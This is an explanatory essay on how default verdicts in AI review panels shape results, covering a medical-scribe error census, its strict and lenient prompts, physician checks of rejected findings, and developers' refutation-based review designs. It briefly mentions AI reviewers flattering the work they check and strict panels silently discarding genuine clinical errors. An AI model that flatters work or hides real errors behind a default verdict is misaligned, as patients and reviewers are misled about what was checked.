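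| What the reviewer judges | What happens if it answers "refuted" | What is lost if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | The report omits the claim | A true claim |
| An alleged error in a text or program | The text or program stands | The chance to correct a real error |

Anthropic adapted the deep-research script from a "bughunter architecture" by replacing code-search tools with web-search tools, according to a comment near the start of the script. The script does not show whether the earlier program had the same default. If it did, Anthropic kept the wording even though its effect reversed, because uncertainty used to leave the inspected code alone and now removes the claim being checked.

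Whether the default is a good one for alleged errors again depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer who gets fifty false bug reports a day may stop reading them and leave real bugs unfixed. In a patient's record, missing one wrong dose may be worse than checking several false alarms. Anyone comparing rejection rates should first establish whether the panels are judging factual claims or alleged errors, because a panel that rejects 90% withholds most of what it was given in the first case and approves most of it in the second.

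### A census of errors in medical notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of three commercial AI scribes, treated alleged errors as "refuted" by default and published its prompts. AI scribes draft a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. The researchers ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through the products and obtained 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. No real patients took part.

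Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It was meant to suggest too many errors rather than too few, and produced 13,678 candidate errors. It then dropped those it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. A candidate counted as an error if both accepted it, and GPT-5.4 decided if they disagreed.

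The prompt instructed the reviewers to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible. It listed grounds such as paraphrase, standard abbreviations, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. It also included the sentence "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." A failed or unreadable reply also counted as a refutation, but this happened only once in 11,796 replies.

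The panel accepted 618 candidates, or 10.5%, and refuted the rest. Accepted errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Another note described a physical examination during a telephone call. Several searches could find the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

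The two reviewers both accepted 423 candidates and disagreed on 812. Requiring both to accept would have kept 7.2% of the candidates, and requiring only one would have kept 20.9%. If their verdicts had been independent, they would have both accepted only about 104 candidates. Some of their agreement must come from errors that were plainly real, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the reviewers shared.

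Claude Opus 5 proposed all the candidates but showed no sign of favouring them when reviewing. It refuted 90.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5.

### The same candidates under a lenient prompt

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the prompt mattered. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again using the same evidence and settings. This time, they instructed it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

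| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

In this system, the wording of the prompt affected the acceptance rate far more than the number of reviewers did. Under the lenient prompt, all 134 candidates that the full panel had accepted passed, along with 889 more. Changing the prompt raised Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate by almost 70 percentage points. Adding a second model and a tiebreak raised it by one point, which may be chance.

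This comes close to the missing direct test of a default verdict, but the prompts differ in more than the default. The lenient prompt includes clinically unimportant errors and matters of documentation practice, which the strict one excludes, so even a reviewer with no doubts would accept more candidates under the lenient prompt. The experiment cannot show how much of the 70 points comes from the sentence about uncertainty.

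The strict prompt also did not reduce all kinds of finding equally. The panel accepted 32.2% of the alleged errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against the transcript. It accepted only 6.1% of the alleged omissions, because deciding whether a fact belonged in the note takes judgement. The lowest rate, 4.5%, was for allegations that a note recorded a plan as done or a possibility as definite. Such errors can be serious. One note recorded a heart tracing as performed when the clinic still had to arrange it, and across the two groups of accepted findings of this type, 44 of 46 were rated critical.

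The acceptance rate for misplaced text changed the most. In the sample, the strict panel accepted 4.3% of these candidates and the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. A reviewer told to refute a candidate can always argue that the fact is somewhere in the note, while one asked what needs correcting may want the fact moved. The strict panel's results therefore favour the errors that are easiest to prove and don't show reliably which errors are common.

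### Checking what the panel rejected

A low acceptance rate could mean that most of the candidates were false or that the panel rejected many real errors. Fox and colleagues checked samples of the rejected findings in three ways and got sharply different results.

GPT-5.5, which had also been on the panel, first examined 40 rejected omissions. It judged three of the rejections wrong. In 26 other cases, it found that the missing fact was unimportant or did not belong in that kind of note. In one, it found that the transcript did not contain the fact, and in the remaining ten, that the fact was elsewhere in the note. Whether those ten should count as errors is debatable, since a doctor who looks for an allergy under "Allergies" may miss it under "Plan".

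A physician co-author of the study then reviewed ten of these 40 omissions, including the three that GPT-5.5 had labeled as wrongly rejected. The physician agreed with eight of the rejections and abstained on two. However, eight of the ten items showed only the relevant part of the note, which made it hard to judge whether a fact appeared elsewhere.

The third check covered candidates that the panel had rated highly important but refuted. The same physician reviewed nine of them, unlabeled and mixed with accepted findings, and judged all nine to be genuine errors. A clinician from outside the study reviewed four others and judged them all genuine. The panel had refuted 1,697 such candidates. If 37% or more were genuine, it discarded more genuine findings than the 618 it accepted.

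That estimate is tentative because the samples are small and the clinicians may themselves have agreed too easily. Together they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and Fox and colleagues included no invented errors to test whether they would reject one. The question also differed between the checks. For the ten omissions, the physician decided whether the study should have counted them, while for the important candidates, both clinicians decided whether the failure was genuine. A real but minor mistake could get a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second.

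The physician confirmed 20 of 21 accepted findings, and the outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. The strict panel therefore seems to have accepted few false alarms but left out an unknown, possibly large number of real errors. That suits a study meant to establish a minimum number of failures. The same panel would be less suitable for approving notes in a hospital, because a note with no accepted findings could still contain real errors if the panel had wrongly refuted the findings that reported them.

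### Doubt against the work, then against the objection

Some practitioners use opposite default verdicts in sequence. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You*, a developer's essay, describes a design for checking code, plans and factual writing. Several models first try to prove the work wrong. If a model constructs an objection but cannot tell whether the objection is correct, it should report the work as refuted and explain why. Other models then try to refute each objection and reject it if they cannot decide.

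The developer intends the first default to prevent flattery and the second to prevent false alarms. Because of their order, if neither stage can settle an objection, the first keeps it and the second removes it, so unresolved doubt favours the work under review. The strict default in the first stage only ensures that the objection is checked again.

For factual writing, the result depends on how the first reviewer words the objection. Suppose a report cites a page for a figure that the page does not contain. If the reviewer objects that the figure is wrong, the second stage may be unable to decide, in which case it rejects the objection and the unsupported figure stays. If the reviewer objects that the cited page does not contain the figure, the second stage can confirm this by reading the page. A system that checks whether claims are supported should therefore pass on objections about support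 without rewording them as objections that the claims are false.

The developer gives each first-stage reviewer a different task, such as looking for security problems, for what happens when the program fails, or for missing evidence, which can reduce shared mistakes. According to the essay, the reviewer that checked correctness missed a fault in how one program handled failure, but the reviewer that checked what would happen if the program could not run found it easily. Another reviewer found counterexamples to a published statement that certain terms appeared nowhere in an archive. The developer had believed the statement after searching only where the terms seemed likely to appear.

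In one run, the first stage produced 29 alleged defects and the second kept five. The developer describes these five as real weaknesses that months of ordinary review had missed, and turned each into an automatic test. The other 24 were, by the developer's account, "plausible-but-wrong" and would have taken a morning of needless repairs. This first-hand account supports preferring few false alarms in code review, but only when wasted time is the main harm. The essay describes no separate check of the 24 rejected findings, so it is evidence that the second stage saved work, but not that all the findings it rejected were wrong.

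The medical census used much the same arrangement, with a deliberately over-inclusive search followed by a panel told to refute the findings. It accepted 10.5% of them, not far from the developer's five in 29. Clinicians reviewed some of the important findings it had rejected and judged all of those genuine. The developer's 24 rejections could be much more reliable, since running a program can often show whether a defect exists, but confirming this would require checking a sample of them.

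Other practitioners also report many false alarms from hostile reviewers. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 develop a piece of economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute it. Codex overturned three claims that Koren had believed, one with a concrete counterexample. A substantial share of its objections were false, however, and some treated standard conventions as errors. Koren treats each objection as "a lead, not a verdict" until a person has checked the algebra. The account covers one problem, one pair of models and one user, and Koren stresses that the resulting mathematics is unverified.

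Koren's second stage has no fixed default verdict, because a person examines each objection. A genuine objection usually includes a counterexample or identifies a step that does not follow, which makes it quicker to check. Checking by hand takes more human time than the developer's automatic second stage, but the person can leave a question open instead of applying a default verdict.

In their June post, Anthropic's staff suggest using one reviewer for each rule that a coding project must follow, and a separate sceptic to review the rules themselves so that the reviewers don't raise too many false positives. They add that most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers. The post gives no error rates for either arrangement, so readers can't tell from it how many real faults the sceptic would cause the reviewers to miss.
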